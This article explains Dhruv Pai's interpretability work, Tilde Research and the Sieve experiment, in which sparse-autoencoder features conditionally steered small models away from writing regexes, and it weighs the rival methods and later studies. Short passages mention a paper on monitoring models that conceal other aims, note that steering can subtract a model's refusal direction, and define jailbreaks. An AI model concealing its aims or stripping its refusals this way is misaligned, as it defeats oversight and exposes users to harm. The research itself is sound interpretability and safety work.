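# Dhruv Pai and Tilde Research on applied sparse autoencoders and model steering

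## Dhruv Pai, Tilde Research and the case for applied interpretability

Dhruv Pai is a machine learning researcher and the co-founder and chief executive of Tilde Research, a small company in the San Francisco Bay Area. Tilde works in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a neural network performs internally. The company wants to use knowledge of a model's internals to make the model more capable, more reliable or cheaper to run, an approach called applied interpretability. Much of the field instead seeks explanation for its own sake or for safety.

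Most of the attention has gone to one result in *Sieve* (Karvonen, Pai and colleagues, 2024), which used features from inside a language model to stop it from writing regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to match text. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks thought this a milestone because, if true, it was the first known use of the technique on a problem that arose in practice rather than one that researchers had set up for the purpose (*Sam Marks's Shortform*).

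### Research at Stanford

Pai began studying interpretability as an undergraduate. An undated profile from the lab Stanford Trustworthy AI Research describes him as a sophomore taking degrees in mathematics and computer science and working with Rylan Schaeffer and Andres Carranza. He was interested in mechanistic interpretability and learning dynamics, the study of how a network changes during training. He liked toy models, which are networks small enough for a researcher to reproduce a puzzling behaviour and examine it completely. He had previously worked in machine learning labs at Harvard, NASA Harvest and the drug company Regeneron.

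The paper from this period that bears most on his later work is a two-page proposal for a 2023 workshop. Pai, Carranza and colleagues (2023), in *FACADE*, wanted to detect adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly so that a model gets it wrong. They proposed to look for the attack in the model's processing instead of in the input. Researchers had already traced a number of circuits, meaning small subnetworks that carry out a recognisable job such as detecting curves in an image. But they had usually begun with a feature they already knew about and then hunted for the circuit behind it. A defender can't do that, because a defender seldom knows in advance which feature an attacker will exploit. So the method had to work without labels, and the paper sets it out in four steps:

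1. Collect the network's internal activity on many inputs and sort it into clusters. The clustering method does not need to know the number of clusters beforehand; a threshold, λ, sets how fine the sorting is. Pai and his co-authors call the clusters pseudoclasses, intermediate groupings that a network forms on the way to its final categories.
2. Find the circuits that form each pseudoclass and carry it through the network, using an existing tool for automatic circuit discovery.
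3. Measure how the geometry of each pseudoclass changes as it passes through those circuits, for example whether its radius or its number of dimensions shrinks.
4. Build a probability distribution over circuits according to how much each contributes to such changes.

Repeating this for a range of λ values gives a picture at several resolutions. A circuit then counts as suspicious if it transforms its data in a way far outside the usual range. Once the distributions exist, a simple probability threshold could flag attacks automatically while the model runs.

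FACADE proposes a method but reports no experiments. Pai and colleagues write that they "envision" gains in robustness, and they note that the method needs enough training examples to capture how activity normally flows. It also assumes that unusual processing is a good sign of an attack, which only experiments could test. A rare but harmless input might also be processed unusually. Still, the paper already contains much of Tilde's later programme: find structure in a model's internal activity without labels, use it to detect a behaviour, and then repair the fault by what the paper calls "surgical tuning of weights".

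The same group's companion paper, *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring* (Carranza, Pai and colleagues, 2023), argued that developers need ways to monitor models that might behave acceptably while concealing other aims. Pai later co-wrote *Bridging Associative Memory and Probabilistic Modeling* (2024) with eleven others. *Dense Associative Memory Through the Lens of Random Features* (2024) cites it among earlier work on networks that recover a stored pattern from a partial or noisy cue.

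### The company

Tilde was active by December 2024, when its research blog published Sieve, a collaboration with Adam Karvonen, an outside researcher. The other authors were Pai, Mason Wang and Ben Keigwin. Tilde's founding date is uncertain, as Startups.fm's *Tilde* gives 2020 and Simplify's *Kernel Engineer Internship* gives 2024, both without evidence. *Latest Tilde Research News & Updates*, from the aggregator Distill Intelligence, relays a company announcement of an $8 million seed round led by the venture firm Khosla Ventures. The claim is second-hand but plausible for a company of this size, which Built In's *Tilde* puts at ten employees.

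Tilde Research's blurb on Built In calls interpretability "the most important problem in the world", and its job advert *ML Researcher* promises "paradigm shifts in throughput, performance, and safety" from a fundamental understanding of models. Both texts are unsigned, so they show how Tilde presents itself to recruits and investors but are only indirect evidence of what Pai thinks. Judging the claim requires knowing what "understanding" a model involves in practice. At the time of Sieve, it mostly involved using a tool called the sparse autoencoder.

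### Activations, features and steering

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. In Google's smallest Gemma 2 model, the list has 2,304 entries. Later layers get all their information about the token and its context through lists like this one, so activations are an obvious place to look for what a model is representing.

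A single entry rarely means anything on its own. The same entry may be high for legal prose, Korean text and closing brackets. The usual hypothesis is that each concept has a direction (a particular pattern across all the entries) and that these directions overlap a little, which allows a model to represent many more concepts than an activation has entries. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts occur at once.

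A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. It takes in an activation x and computes

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

Here W_e is a matrix and b_e a list of offsets, both learned in training, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result f is another list, usually many times longer than x, and each of its entries is one feature. An entry of zero means that the feature is inactive on this token. The SAE then tries to rebuild the original activation from the features:

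x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of the matrix W_d is the direction of one feature. If only features 17 and 902 are active on some token, at strengths 4 and 1.5, then x̂ is 4 times the direction of feature 17 plus 1.5 times the direction of feature 902, plus the fixed offset b_d. Anthropic's researchers write on the Transformer Circuits Thread that a small set of active features, out of a large pool, "explains" the activation.

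Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make a loss as small as possible. The version in Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, a post by another interpretability company, has two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths of all the features, multiplied by a constant, β, that the researcher picks. Without the second term, an SAE with twice as many features as x has entries could use one feature for the positive part of each entry and another for the negative part, which would rebuild x perfectly but reveal nothing. The second term penalizes feature activity, so training favors directions that account for much of x with only a few active features. Raising β reduces the number of active features, which makes them easier to read but the reconstruction less accurate, and no value of β is correct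 in itself.

An SAE is trained without a list of concepts to find, so its features start out unnamed. A person, or often another language model, labels each feature by inspecting the passages on which it is strongly active and guessing what they have in common. Many features match a recognisable concept. However, a label can be wrong or too broad, and a concept of interest may be spread over several features or missing altogether.

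A named feature has two uses. It can serve as a detector, where the program computes one entry of f and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. This takes little compute, since one feature needs only one row of W_e. The feature can also be used for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. To strengthen a concept, the program adds a multiple of the feature's direction to x. To suppress the concept in the example above, it subtracts 4 times the direction of feature 17 and leaves the rest of x unchanged, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Conditional steering combines the two uses by editing x only on tokens where a chosen feature is active.

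Linear probes are an older and simpler alternative to SAEs for detecting concepts. A researcher gathers examples with and without the concept, records the activations, and trains a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the entries of x to decide whether the concept is present. The weights also form a direction that can be used for steering, so a probe can do both jobs of an SAE feature. However, a probe requires the researcher to know the concept and have labelled examples before starting, whereas an SAE first supplies a large stock of candidate features for the user to search.

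That difference is why a business might care. A company that deploys a language model tends to discover its faults one at a time, when customers complain. It may be able to describe a fault clearly but have only a handful of examples. If an existing SAE already has a feature that fires on the unwanted behaviour, the company can detect and control that behaviour without commissioning a labelled dataset, and it can use the same SAE for the next complaint. Somebody else may also have paid to train the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained and released, though for Llama models they relied on custom SAEs specialised in code.

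Companies have begun to try this. Goodfire describes working with the Japanese firm Rakuten to detect personal data in text, using probes that read SAE features instead of raw activations. Goodfire concedes that the practical value of SAE features "remains contested", especially compared with ordinary linear probes. It adds that most comparisons have used clean, well-labelled data similar to the data the tool later handles, conditions under which a probe ought to do well. Goodfire sells interpretability and has an interest in saying so, but the point is fair. SAEs are claimed to help when labels are scarce or the data shift, and a test with plentiful labels can't show that advantage.

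### The argument and its premises

Put together from its adverts and mission statements, Tilde's case for applied interpretability goes roughly like this:

1. A trained model has parts that researchers can identify and understand.
2. Someone who understands a part can change what it does while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour more or less alone.
3. Changes made in this way bring gains in throughput (how much text a model processes in a given time), performance and safety that are larger or cheaper than those from the methods developers already use.

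If all of that is true, understanding models is a sound commercial investment as well as interesting science. Each step needs a different kind of evidence.

Finding features with an SAE doesn't establish that a model has parts one can understand, because the training procedure produces a list of features for any activations. A low loss shows that the features summarise the activations compactly, but not that the model computes with them. To test that, somebody has to change a feature and see whether the behaviour changes in the way one would expect from its name. Even then, a direction that reliably tracks a concept may not give control over it, because the later layers may take their information about the concept from elsewhere.

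Steering is precise when it has few side effects. Feature directions overlap, so subtracting one disturbs others to some degree, and a feature named for one behaviour may also be active where that behaviour is harmless or even wanted. Conditional steering limits these side effects because the model runs exactly as before until the chosen feature fires. Customers need to know what side effects remain as well as how often the unwanted behaviour disappears, so experiments need to measure both.

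A more basic objection is that developers can improve models without understanding them. Most progress in AI has come from more data, more computing power and trial and error. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a long survey by researchers sympathetic to the field, accept that AI capabilities do not depend on humans understanding the mechanisms behind them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that someone who would rather build better models first and see later whether theory is needed should at least hope that others are working on the theory. The essay compares doing without it to an epidemiologist doing without genetics. This seems right as a defence of the science, but it is less help to a start-up, which may run out of seed money before a theory that takes decades to develop becomes useful.

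"Understanding" a model can also mean different things. Steering with an SAE adds a little computation to every token, so it can't speed a model up directly, although it may save time if users have fewer bad outputs to regenerate. Gains in throughput come from other work, such as redesigning a model's architecture or rewriting kernels, the low-level programs that carry out its arithmetic on graphics processors. Tilde does both. In its advert on Simplify, it seeks an intern for autumn 2026 to write such kernels, and it has since published on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights in training. This work requires understanding models in a sense, but that understanding is an engineer's knowledge of hardware and training, and success there would not make SAE features more useful. Making a model faster would not make it safer either. Steering works equally well for making a model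 more or less safe, since a person who can find the direction behind its refusals can subtract it.

The comparison with existing methods gives sceptics their strongest objection. A developer who dislikes something a model does can ask it to stop, fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the preferred behaviour), or fit a linear probe. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared such methods with SAEs on a common benchmark and found that simple baselines steered models better than SAEs did. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, have since disputed this finding in part. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained in a talk that the team had given up on complete reverse-engineering and would judge its work by measurable tasks tied to concrete safety goals. One of his reasons, given in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda,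 2025), was a case at Anthropic in which simple activation steering had worked better than more complex methods.

This last example partly supports Tilde, because simple steering still edits a model's activations, and its success suggests that working on the internals can be useful. But it also casts doubt on whether that work requires an SAE. Settling that question in Tilde's favour would take a real customer task on which an SAE feature does better than simpler methods that have been given a fair trial.

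## How Sieve stopped a model from writing regular expressions

The task in Sieve came from Benchify, a start-up that used a language model to write fuzz tests. A fuzz test runs a program on many varied inputs and checks each output against a rule that a correct program would obey. Tests that used regular expressions, or regexes, were a problem for Benchify because they more often reported bugs in code that had none.

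Suppose a program checks whether a string is a valid date, and the model tests it with a regex for four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens. That pattern also matches 2024-13-45, so when the program correctly rejects the string, the test reports the rejection as a bug. Ordinary string methods, such as splitting the text at its hyphens, leave less room for such subtle mistakes. Benchify found that the model was much more likely to write a test free of false alarms when it used string methods, even if the test covered less.

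According to Marks, Benchify had already tried better prompts and having another model rewrite the answers, but discarded both approaches. Its instructions were long and complicated, and the model struggled to follow all of them at once. When Benchify changed the prompt to deal with regexes, the model neglected something else. Benchify therefore needed a way to stop the regexes without changing the prompt.

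Marks credits Adam Karvonen with spotting the problem. Karvonen lists the work in his CV as independent consulting, done between September 2024 and January 2025 for a start-up backed by Y Combinator. He also puts an asterisk beside his own name and Pai's in Sieve's author list, which usually means equal contribution.

### Two models and their autoencoders

The team ran the experiment on two small models, one from Google and one from Meta. The Google model was almost certainly the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, although the README in Tilde's code repository is inconsistent. Its sample code names "gemma-2b-it", a first-generation Gemma model, but loads an SAE from Gemma Scope, which covers Gemma 2 models. That program would fail at the first multiplication, because the older model's activations have 2,048 entries and the SAE takes 2,304. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation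 Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) pairs a Gemma Scope feature with Gemma 2 2B, so the README has probably dropped a "2" from the model's name.

In this example, Karvonen and colleagues load an SAE that reads activations at layer 8. It has about 16,000 features, of which an average of 71 are active on each token. Google DeepMind trained it on the base model, so a feature may fire a little differently in the instruction-tuned version that Benchify's task requires.

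For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the team trained its own SAEs on a billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions. Tilde Research's *sieve_coding*, the page that accompanies the released SAEs, reports a training time of around nine hours on an A100 data-centre graphics processor. These are TopK SAEs, which keep the k strongest features on each token and set the others to zero, so they need no penalty on feature strength to limit the number of active features. Tilde used k = 64 and k = 512, and trained SAEs for layers 8, 10 and 12. The Llama feature in Sieve's code comes from layer 8.

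Nine hours is not much computing time, but Tilde Research advises against using these SAEs for general purposes because their training data were so narrow. A company could reuse them to address another complaint only if that complaint also concerned code.

### How the steering works

Someone first has to choose features that fire on regexes, commonly by searching the features' labels. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), for example, uses labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, to pick out features related to code. It is safer to also test how well the features detect regexes. Sieve's repository includes a script that compares SAE features, steering vectors and linear probes as detectors. The code identifies the chosen features by number, so anyone who wants to suppress a different behaviour has to change those numbers by hand.

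While the model writes, an added function called a hook intercepts layer 8's activation for each token. Marks, who looked at the code, reports that the hook computes only the chosen features and then shifts the activation along their directions. Computing one feature in Gemma 2 2B takes 2,304 multiplications, compared with roughly 38 million for all 16,000. The hook passes the activation, edited or not, to the next layer. The remaining layers run as usual, the model picks its next token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. An edit can therefore change only what the model has yet to write, so a useful feature has to fire before the model commits to a regex.

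Sieve has three versions of SAE steering, which differ in when the hook makes an edit. Let xₜ be the activation at token t, fₜ the strength of the regex feature there, d the feature's direction (scaled to length 1) and α the steering strength. A negative α pushes the model away from regexes. Constant steering edits every token, whatever the value of fₜ:

x′ₜ = xₜ + αd for every token t

This is the usual form of feature steering. For instance, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses it with α fixed at 5.

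Conditional steering per token makes the same edit only where the feature exceeds a threshold, θ:

x′ₜ = xₜ + αd if fₜ > θ

x′ₜ = xₜ otherwise

Conditional steering per input makes one decision for the whole text:

x′ₜ = xₜ + αd for every token t, if fₛ > θ for at least one token s in the input

x′ₜ = xₜ for every token t otherwise

The README names the two conditional rules without writing them out, and these formulas express them in their simplest form. The size of the edit may vary too. Marks describes the hook as shifting activations by "a corresponding amount", which suggests that a stronger feature gets a larger correction. One rule that works this way removes whatever part of the activation lies along d:

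x′ₜ = xₜ − (xₜ · d)d

Here xₜ · d means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation* is a precedent for deciding once per input whether to steer, with rules such as refusing if the input is about hate speech. This suits refusal because one decision settles the whole reply. A regex takes up only a few tokens in a long test, so deciding at each token seems a better fit. Benchify's prompt could also cause problems for the per-input rule, because an instruction not to use regexes has to mention them. If the mention makes the feature fire, the rule will turn on steering for every request, which is the same as constant steering.

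### An example with two tokens

In this example with invented numbers, an activation has only two entries, x₁ and x₂, and the regex feature has the direction d = (0.6, 0.8). With α = −5, each edit adds (−3, −4) to the activation. The feature's strength is f = ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 2), and the threshold is 1. The two tokens are `re`, the name of Python's regex library, and `return`, a common programming word.

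| | `re` | `return` |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (5, 5) | (4, −3) |
| Feature strength | 5 | 0 |
| After constant steering | (2, 1) | (1, −7) |
| After conditional steering per token | (2, 1) | (4, −3) |

Both methods bring the feature on `re` down to zero. The feature was already inactive on `return`, but constant steering still moves the activation there by a distance of 5, which equals the activation's own length. Later layers then receive an activation far from the one the model computed. Conditional steering per token doesn't change the activation on `return`. Steering per input would shift both tokens here, since the feature fires on one of them, but would have no effect on a text in which it never fired.

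The rule that removes the part along d gives (0.8, −0.6) for `re`. It leaves the unrelated token `return` unchanged even without a threshold, because its activation happens to be at right angles to d. In a real model, few activations would be exactly at right angles to the feature, so without a threshold this rule would slightly change almost every activation.

Constant steering can have unexpected side effects. Hao and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with a Gemma Scope feature for French and measured how well the model predicted a random sample of texts. Steering improved predictions most on a French text and worsened them most on a Dutch one. Steering with a regex feature might similarly disrupt how the model handles code that only resembles a regex, such as a file path full of slashes and asterisks.

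### The competing methods

Karvonen and colleagues compared SAE steering with two methods that learn a direction from labelled examples. Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, starts from pairs of texts, one showing the behaviour and one not. For each pair, the researcher records the activation at the last token of both texts and subtracts one from the other. Averaging these differences gives a steering vector, v, and the edit has the same form as before:

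v = average of (x⁺ − x⁻) over all the pairs

x′ₜ = xₜ + αv for every token t

If x⁺ comes from code that uses regexes and x⁻ from similar code that doesn't, a negative α should discourage regexes. Any other difference between the texts also ends up in v, so if the examples with regexes are longer or deal more often with text processing, steering against v will also discourage long outputs or text processing.

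The other baseline was the linear probe. Marks says the team tested probe directions for both detecting regexes and steering, using datasets it had built itself. Probes also took longer to evaluate, since the team first had to generate the data and train them.

Conditional SAE steering could beat these methods for two reasons, because it combines a direction found by an SAE with a rule about when to use it. Any improvement over a constant steering vector might come entirely from the rule. The repository's example settings also include constant SAE steering. Comparing that with the constant steering vector tests the direction, and comparing it with conditional SAE steering tests the rule. Showing that the SAE makes a better conditional system would also require a comparison with a system that uses a probe to decide when to steer.

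How well a steering vector competes depends heavily on the examples used to make it. When Hao and colleagues steered Llama 3 70B with vectors made from a single pair of examples, its score on a general knowledge test fell by an average of 60%, compared with 7.4% for vectors made from 55 pairs. Their vectors were for traits such as honesty and extraversion, so the figures don't carry over to regexes, but a vector made from a few poor examples would be easy to beat. They also found that steering vectors worked reliably only on text like the examples used to make them. This should matter less to Benchify than to most companies, because it sends the model much the same kind of request every time.

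### Measurements and result

Steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction stops it from writing working regexes, because its output turns into gibberish. The team therefore had to measure how each method affected the quality of the tests as well as how often it removed the regexes. For each method, the team produced 200 generations and repeated the evaluation across a range of steering strengths, which took about eight hours on one graphics processor. A language model judged the quality of the output. It could read hundreds of tests cheaply, but it didn't directly measure whether the tests raised false alarms when run, which was what Benchify wanted to know.

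The team also used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics, to check for wider damage to the model. Such damage is a risk of steering. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that strengthening a model's refusals through SAE features lowered its scores on several benchmarks, even for safe inputs with no apparent connection to refusal.

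MMLU is a fair test of constant steering, which edits every token of every question, but an easy test of conditional steering. Questions about law and physics seldom involve regexes, so a decent detector will hardly ever fire and the model will answer as it did before. A good score is therefore useful evidence that the feature rarely fires on unrelated text, but weak evidence about side effects a programmer would notice, such as worse code where the feature fires by mistake or where a regex was the right choice. For Benchify, which could switch steering on only when it wanted a fuzz test, the quality of the tests was the more relevant measure.

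The team used Pareto dominance to compare methods on two measures at once. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose a steering vector halves the use of regexes and lowers test quality by one point. An SAE feature dominates that result if, at some strength, it removes at least as many regexes, lowers quality by no more than one point, and does better on at least one of the two. If it removes more regexes but lowers quality by two points, neither dominates, and the choice depends on what the user cares about.

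Changing α trades steering strength against damage, and the best trade-offs a method can reach form its Pareto frontier. Testing one method at a good strength and its rival at a bad one is a common way to get a misleading result, and comparing frontiers avoids this. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* had used the same approach to compare ordinary steering vectors with versions rebuilt from SAE features.

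Karvonen and colleagues report Pareto dominance for the SAE-based methods, meaning that steering with SAE features could reduce regexes with less loss of quality than the alternatives tested. Their repository shows the frontiers for the different models. Marks was surprised at how few side effects there were. Karvonen's CV describes the method as "convincingly beating baseline methods".

A method that is only slightly better at every point still dominates, so dominance shows the order of the methods but not the size of the gaps between them. Small gaps can be due to chance. If half of 200 generations contain a regex, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so two methods a few points apart could easily change order in a second run. Luck is a less likely explanation when the results agree across two models from different companies, with SAEs trained by different teams.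 The evidence for Sieve still covers only one behaviour in one kind of code.

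## Does Sieve show that sparse autoencoders are useful?

Marks welcomed Sieve as a milestone and, in *All of Sam Marks's Comments + Replies*, suggested two possible reasons why it had succeeded where other methods had not.

One was a shortage of labelled data. Marks had often argued that interpretability would be most useful where something structural prevents researchers from collecting the examples a probe needs. He doubted that regexes were such a case. Getting good examples seemed "tricky and annoying" to him, but he guessed that someone skilled at generating synthetic data could train a probe that beat the SAE. He thought there was about a 30% chance that the authors had just been unlucky with their probe data. Even then, an SAE would have spared Benchify the need for that skill, which is worth something to a small company, though it is a more modest achievement than doing something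 a probe can't.

The other reason was that steering had few side effects. This surprised Marks more, because he expected a well-written prompt to specify a behaviour at least as precisely as a feature could. He attributed the result to Benchify's long instructions, and guessed that larger models would not need steering because they follow detailed instructions better. Both of Sieve's models were small, so its results can't be evidence against that guess. Marks thought steering might still be needed for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules.

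Another commenter found the small side effects less surprising, since conditional steering applies only to some inputs, while a prompt is present on all of them. On this view, the method's precision depends mostly on how well the feature detects regexes.

### Cheaper ways to avoid a regex

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked why Benchify couldn't use rejection sampling, which means generating code, discarding whatever breaks the rule, and trying again. An ordinary program can spot most regexes by looking for calls to Python's regex library, so rejection sampling needs no access to the model's internals. Marks replied that Benchify would probably have to discard whole blocks of code instead of single lines. He wondered whether regexes were too common for the method to work, and urged the team to test it.

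Karvonen, in *All of Adam Karvonen's Comments + Replies*, called rejection sampling a strong baseline that the team hadn't considered, and suspected it would do well. He agreed with Marks about blocks. By the time a model writes a line containing a regex, it may already have skipped the imports or variables that another solution needs.

Sieve claims to beat the baselines but leaves out rejection sampling, which a lead author expected to be strong. This is a serious gap in its evidence. Rejection sampling also has an advantage over any kind of steering, because the unedited model writes every test that Benchify keeps, so there is no damage from steering to measure.

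Its weakness is cost. Suppose a model breaks each of n rules with probability p, the failures are independent, and the program discards the whole answer whenever any rule is broken. Then

expected attempts per success = 1 / (1 − p)ⁿ

A commenter defended steering by calculating how many attempts rejection sampling needs per success. If a model breaks one rule 10% of the time, a success takes 1.11 attempts on average. Cutting the failure rate to 1% lowers this to 1.01, which hardly justifies an SAE. With 20 such rules, the same cut lowers the average from about 8.2 attempts to 1.2, so a company with many rules could find rejection sampling expensive.

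Benchify had only one rule that its prompt couldn't enforce. It would need two attempts per test if 50% of attempts failed, and ten only if 90% did. The figure of 1.2 also holds only if someone can find a good feature for each of the 20 rules and 20 edits to the same activations don't interfere. A company could also combine the methods, using steering to make regexes rarer and rejection sampling to catch the rest.

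Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, had suggested a less resource-intensive variant on 1 December, two weeks before Sieve came out. The program would check for regexes about every 100 tokens. If it found one, it would go back about 100 tokens, insert a comment such as "Don't use regex here", and let the model continue. Pai replied the next day that this was a reasonable baseline, but that it required resampling that takes a lot of compute and that inserting the comment usefully would be difficult. The team had also tried repeating the instruction just before the model began to write, but the model followed it no better. Pai called this result "very circumstantial evidence", though he saw no principled reason why repeating the instruction should work much worse than Conmy's method.

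Conmy's comment might work better than a reminder at the start because it would appear in the code right where the model had just gone wrong, while a reminder is more easily lost among everything else in a long prompt. The method may also need less extra computation than Pai feared. Each correction repeats only about 100 tokens, and another commenter noted that caching, which saves the model's earlier computations for reuse, should reduce the work further. Pai's objections were sensible predictions, but an experiment would have been better evidence.

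Shlegeris also doubted that the hook was fast enough for a real product. Sieve ran on Transformers, a library that is convenient for research but much slower than dedicated serving software such as vLLM. Karvonen answered that the team had chosen it to keep the demonstration simple. One commenter proposed a plausible engineering fix, which was to build the edit into an extra, mostly empty layer that vLLM could run as part of a slightly deeper model. In a model with 32 layers, such as Llama 3.1 8B, that would add roughly 3% to the computation.

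Benchify never put the system into production. Karvonen explained that the company was giving priority to parts of its software unrelated to machine learning, so the decision was not a judgment of the method. Still, it means that programmers never found out whether Sieve gave them fewer false alarms. Karvonen said the team was now looking for tasks where a program can't recognise success by matching strings, since steering is most likely to be practical there. Regexes were an awkward first task because a program can find them with a text search, which wouldn't work for something like a condescending tone.

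### Detecting a concept

Sieve used SAE features both to detect regexes and to steer the model away from them. Later studies have mostly tested detection and steering separately, and the results differ.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) count Sieve among three promising results for SAEs, but object that each covers "a single example in detail" and that the baselines vary in rigour. They tested detection on 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

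For every text, the team recorded the model's activation at the last token. They trained five kinds of ordinary probe directly on this activation. To build an SAE probe, they found the features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a linear classifier on them. They then imitated a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to fresh data. If SAE probes are useful, the practitioner should do better when they are among the available methods. Choosing the method on validation data guards against lucky results, since a researcher who tries enough SAEs and reports the best test result will sometimes beat the baselines by chance.

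With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Labels were plentiful in that test, but the team also tested conditions where SAEs were supposed to have an advantage. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any of 20 training set sizes, which went down to two examples. They also didn't help when one answer was rare or when the team corrupted up to half the labels.

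SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature, labelled as detecting "mentions of living rooms", picked out English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) When the team translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't fire on the French phrase. A regex feature might similarly miss regexes in another programming language. That would be a problem for anyone hoping to use the feature elsewhere, though it would matter little to Benchify, whose requests are much alike.

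The finding most relevant to Sieve is that the results depended heavily on the baseline. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. The team then let SAE probes use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and their win rate rose to 19.6% in a test on 60 datasets. When the team gave ordinary probes a comparable improvement by letting them learn which tokens to concentrate on, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about this research, calls the revised findings "substantially more negative". These results make Marks's 30% look low. An ordinary probe that matches the SAE on regexes probably exists, even if Karvonen and colleagues didn't find it.

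Kantamneni and colleagues didn't test selecting features by name. They selected features using the labelled examples, and with two examples many features will differ between them by chance. A person who searches for "regular expression" in a catalogue of named features is using knowledge that isn't in the examples, and could find a detector without any examples. If SAEs have an advantage in detection when labels are scarce, it may come from this kind of search.

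In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. According to Goodfire's summary, they found that SAE probes generalised less well to unfamiliar data than ordinary probes did. The two negative studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. Both studies classified whole prompts, whereas Sieve has to classify text at each token, while the model is still generating it.

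Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* covers a task closer to Sieve's in this respect. The probes classified each token of a user's message as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained them on messages written by a language model and tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. On the real messages, SAE probes missed less personal data than probes on raw activations, including a newer type of probe that Goodfire had tuned extensively.

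This surprised Goodfire, which offers several possible explanations. The gap between invented and real messages may have been wider than the shifts in earlier studies. The SAE was fairly small, with 32,768 features, and much of the text was in Japanese, which the underlying Llama model doesn't officially support. In a test using only English text similar to the training data, ordinary probes did better. So the result is less encouraging for Sieve than it first appears, because Python is familiar to a model trained on large amounts of code.

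Goodfire also fine-tuned a much smaller model for the task. This model matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of personal data, and did better when finding at least half of an item was enough. Goodfire's remaining argument for SAEs is that a company can add new probes to the same SAE without retraining a model or disturbing the existing probes.

Two other findings support Tilde's general case more than they support SAEs. When Goodfire asked Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data, it scored 51% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. A probe reading the same model's activations scored 96%. Access to a model's internals can therefore be very useful, though ordinary probes offer it too. Rakuten also deployed the system, which Goodfire calls the first known enterprise use of SAEs as a guardrail for language models. But that system detects without steering, and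 Goodfire didn't use the SAE's decoder, which contains the directions Sieve needs.

### Steering with it

AxBench, the benchmark on which Wu and colleagues found SAEs weaker than simple baselines, tests whether a method can insert a chosen concept into a model's replies. A language model acts as judge and gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), following the user's instruction (I) and writing fluently (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

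score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. In one example from Jørgensen and Hansen, a model steered towards alcohol was asked how to wish someone good evening in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning to drink responsibly. The answer scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. In another example, a user asked about Montgomery, Alabama, and a model steered towards China described the sights of Beijing. That answer scored zero.

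Jørgensen and Hansen argue that Wu and colleagues underestimated SAEs, partly because of the labels on the features. They relabelled features in Gemma 2 9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. A feature got the label "baseball" if it fired often in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They kept only the best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all. With these changes, SAE steering still did worse than prompting, but on several of the sites it performed about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

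Much of the weakness therefore lay in how people had chosen and labelled the features. But the remedy uses labelled data, and SAEs were attractive mainly because they could do without it. Jørgensen and Hansen could also concentrate on concepts for which the SAE had a good feature, whereas a customer's complaint is fixed in advance and there may be no good feature for it. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it less useful in production than in research.

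They had little success in steering Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model on which Sieve reported good results. They used publicly released SAEs, while Tilde had trained its own on code, so specialised training may account for the difference. The task may matter just as much, because AxBench requires a model to bring up something irrelevant to the request, which takes strong steering on every token. Sieve only had to weaken a feature where it was already active, and the model could still write a good test by using string methods instead. AxBench scores, good or bad, are therefore only weak evidence about Sieve.

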